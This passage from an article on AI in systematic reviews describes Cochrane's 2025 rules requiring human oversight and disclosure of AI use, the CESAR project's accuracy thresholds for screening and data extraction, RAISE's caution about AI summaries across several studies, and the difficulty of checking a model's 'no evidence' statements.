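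Adding the reviewers' judgements about bias to the input might work better, because the model could then learn when the verdict applies. Both ideas are still proposals. As with sceptical prompts, a fair test must count false doubt and false certainty separately.

### Human checking

Cochrane and three other organisations involved in systematic reviews published joint rules on AI use in November 2025. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) makes review authors responsible for everything in their review, including errors introduced by AI. They may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the review, and a person must oversee it. They should disclose AI use when it drafts text about the overall strength of the evidence or its implications for research, which includes statements such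 as "there is insufficient evidence" and "further trials are needed".

Flemyng's newer guidance, *Right tool, right job*, advises authors to "proceed with mitigations" when they use any tool based on a language model. They must either check its output themselves or test the tool within their own review. Cochrane is running such tests on about 15 review updates in its CESAR project. It will stop using a tool that, for example, finds fewer than 80% of the relevant studies during screening or makes major errors in more than 3% of the data it extracts. The published limits cover screening, data extraction and ease of use, but not written conclusions.

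RAISE, the guidance behind these rules, may be stricter about summaries. According to *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, an unofficial guide from the review software company Nested Knowledge, RAISE does not recommend using AI to summarise results across several studies. It describes AI as better suited to describing simple elements of a single study or writing a plain-language version of a synthesis that people have already done. If this reading is correct, reviewers should not yet rely on a model for the task that most of these remedies are meant to improve.

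The rules apply to people who write reviews for these organisations, so they don't protect a patient who asks a chatbot. People who check AI summaries can also miss errors, as Wallace and colleagues found when they used medically trained raters.

To check a no-evidence statement properly, a person has to look beyond the passages the model used. For the answer about mouthguards, that would mean reading the two rejected trials in full and searching again for "occlusal splint" and "bruxism".
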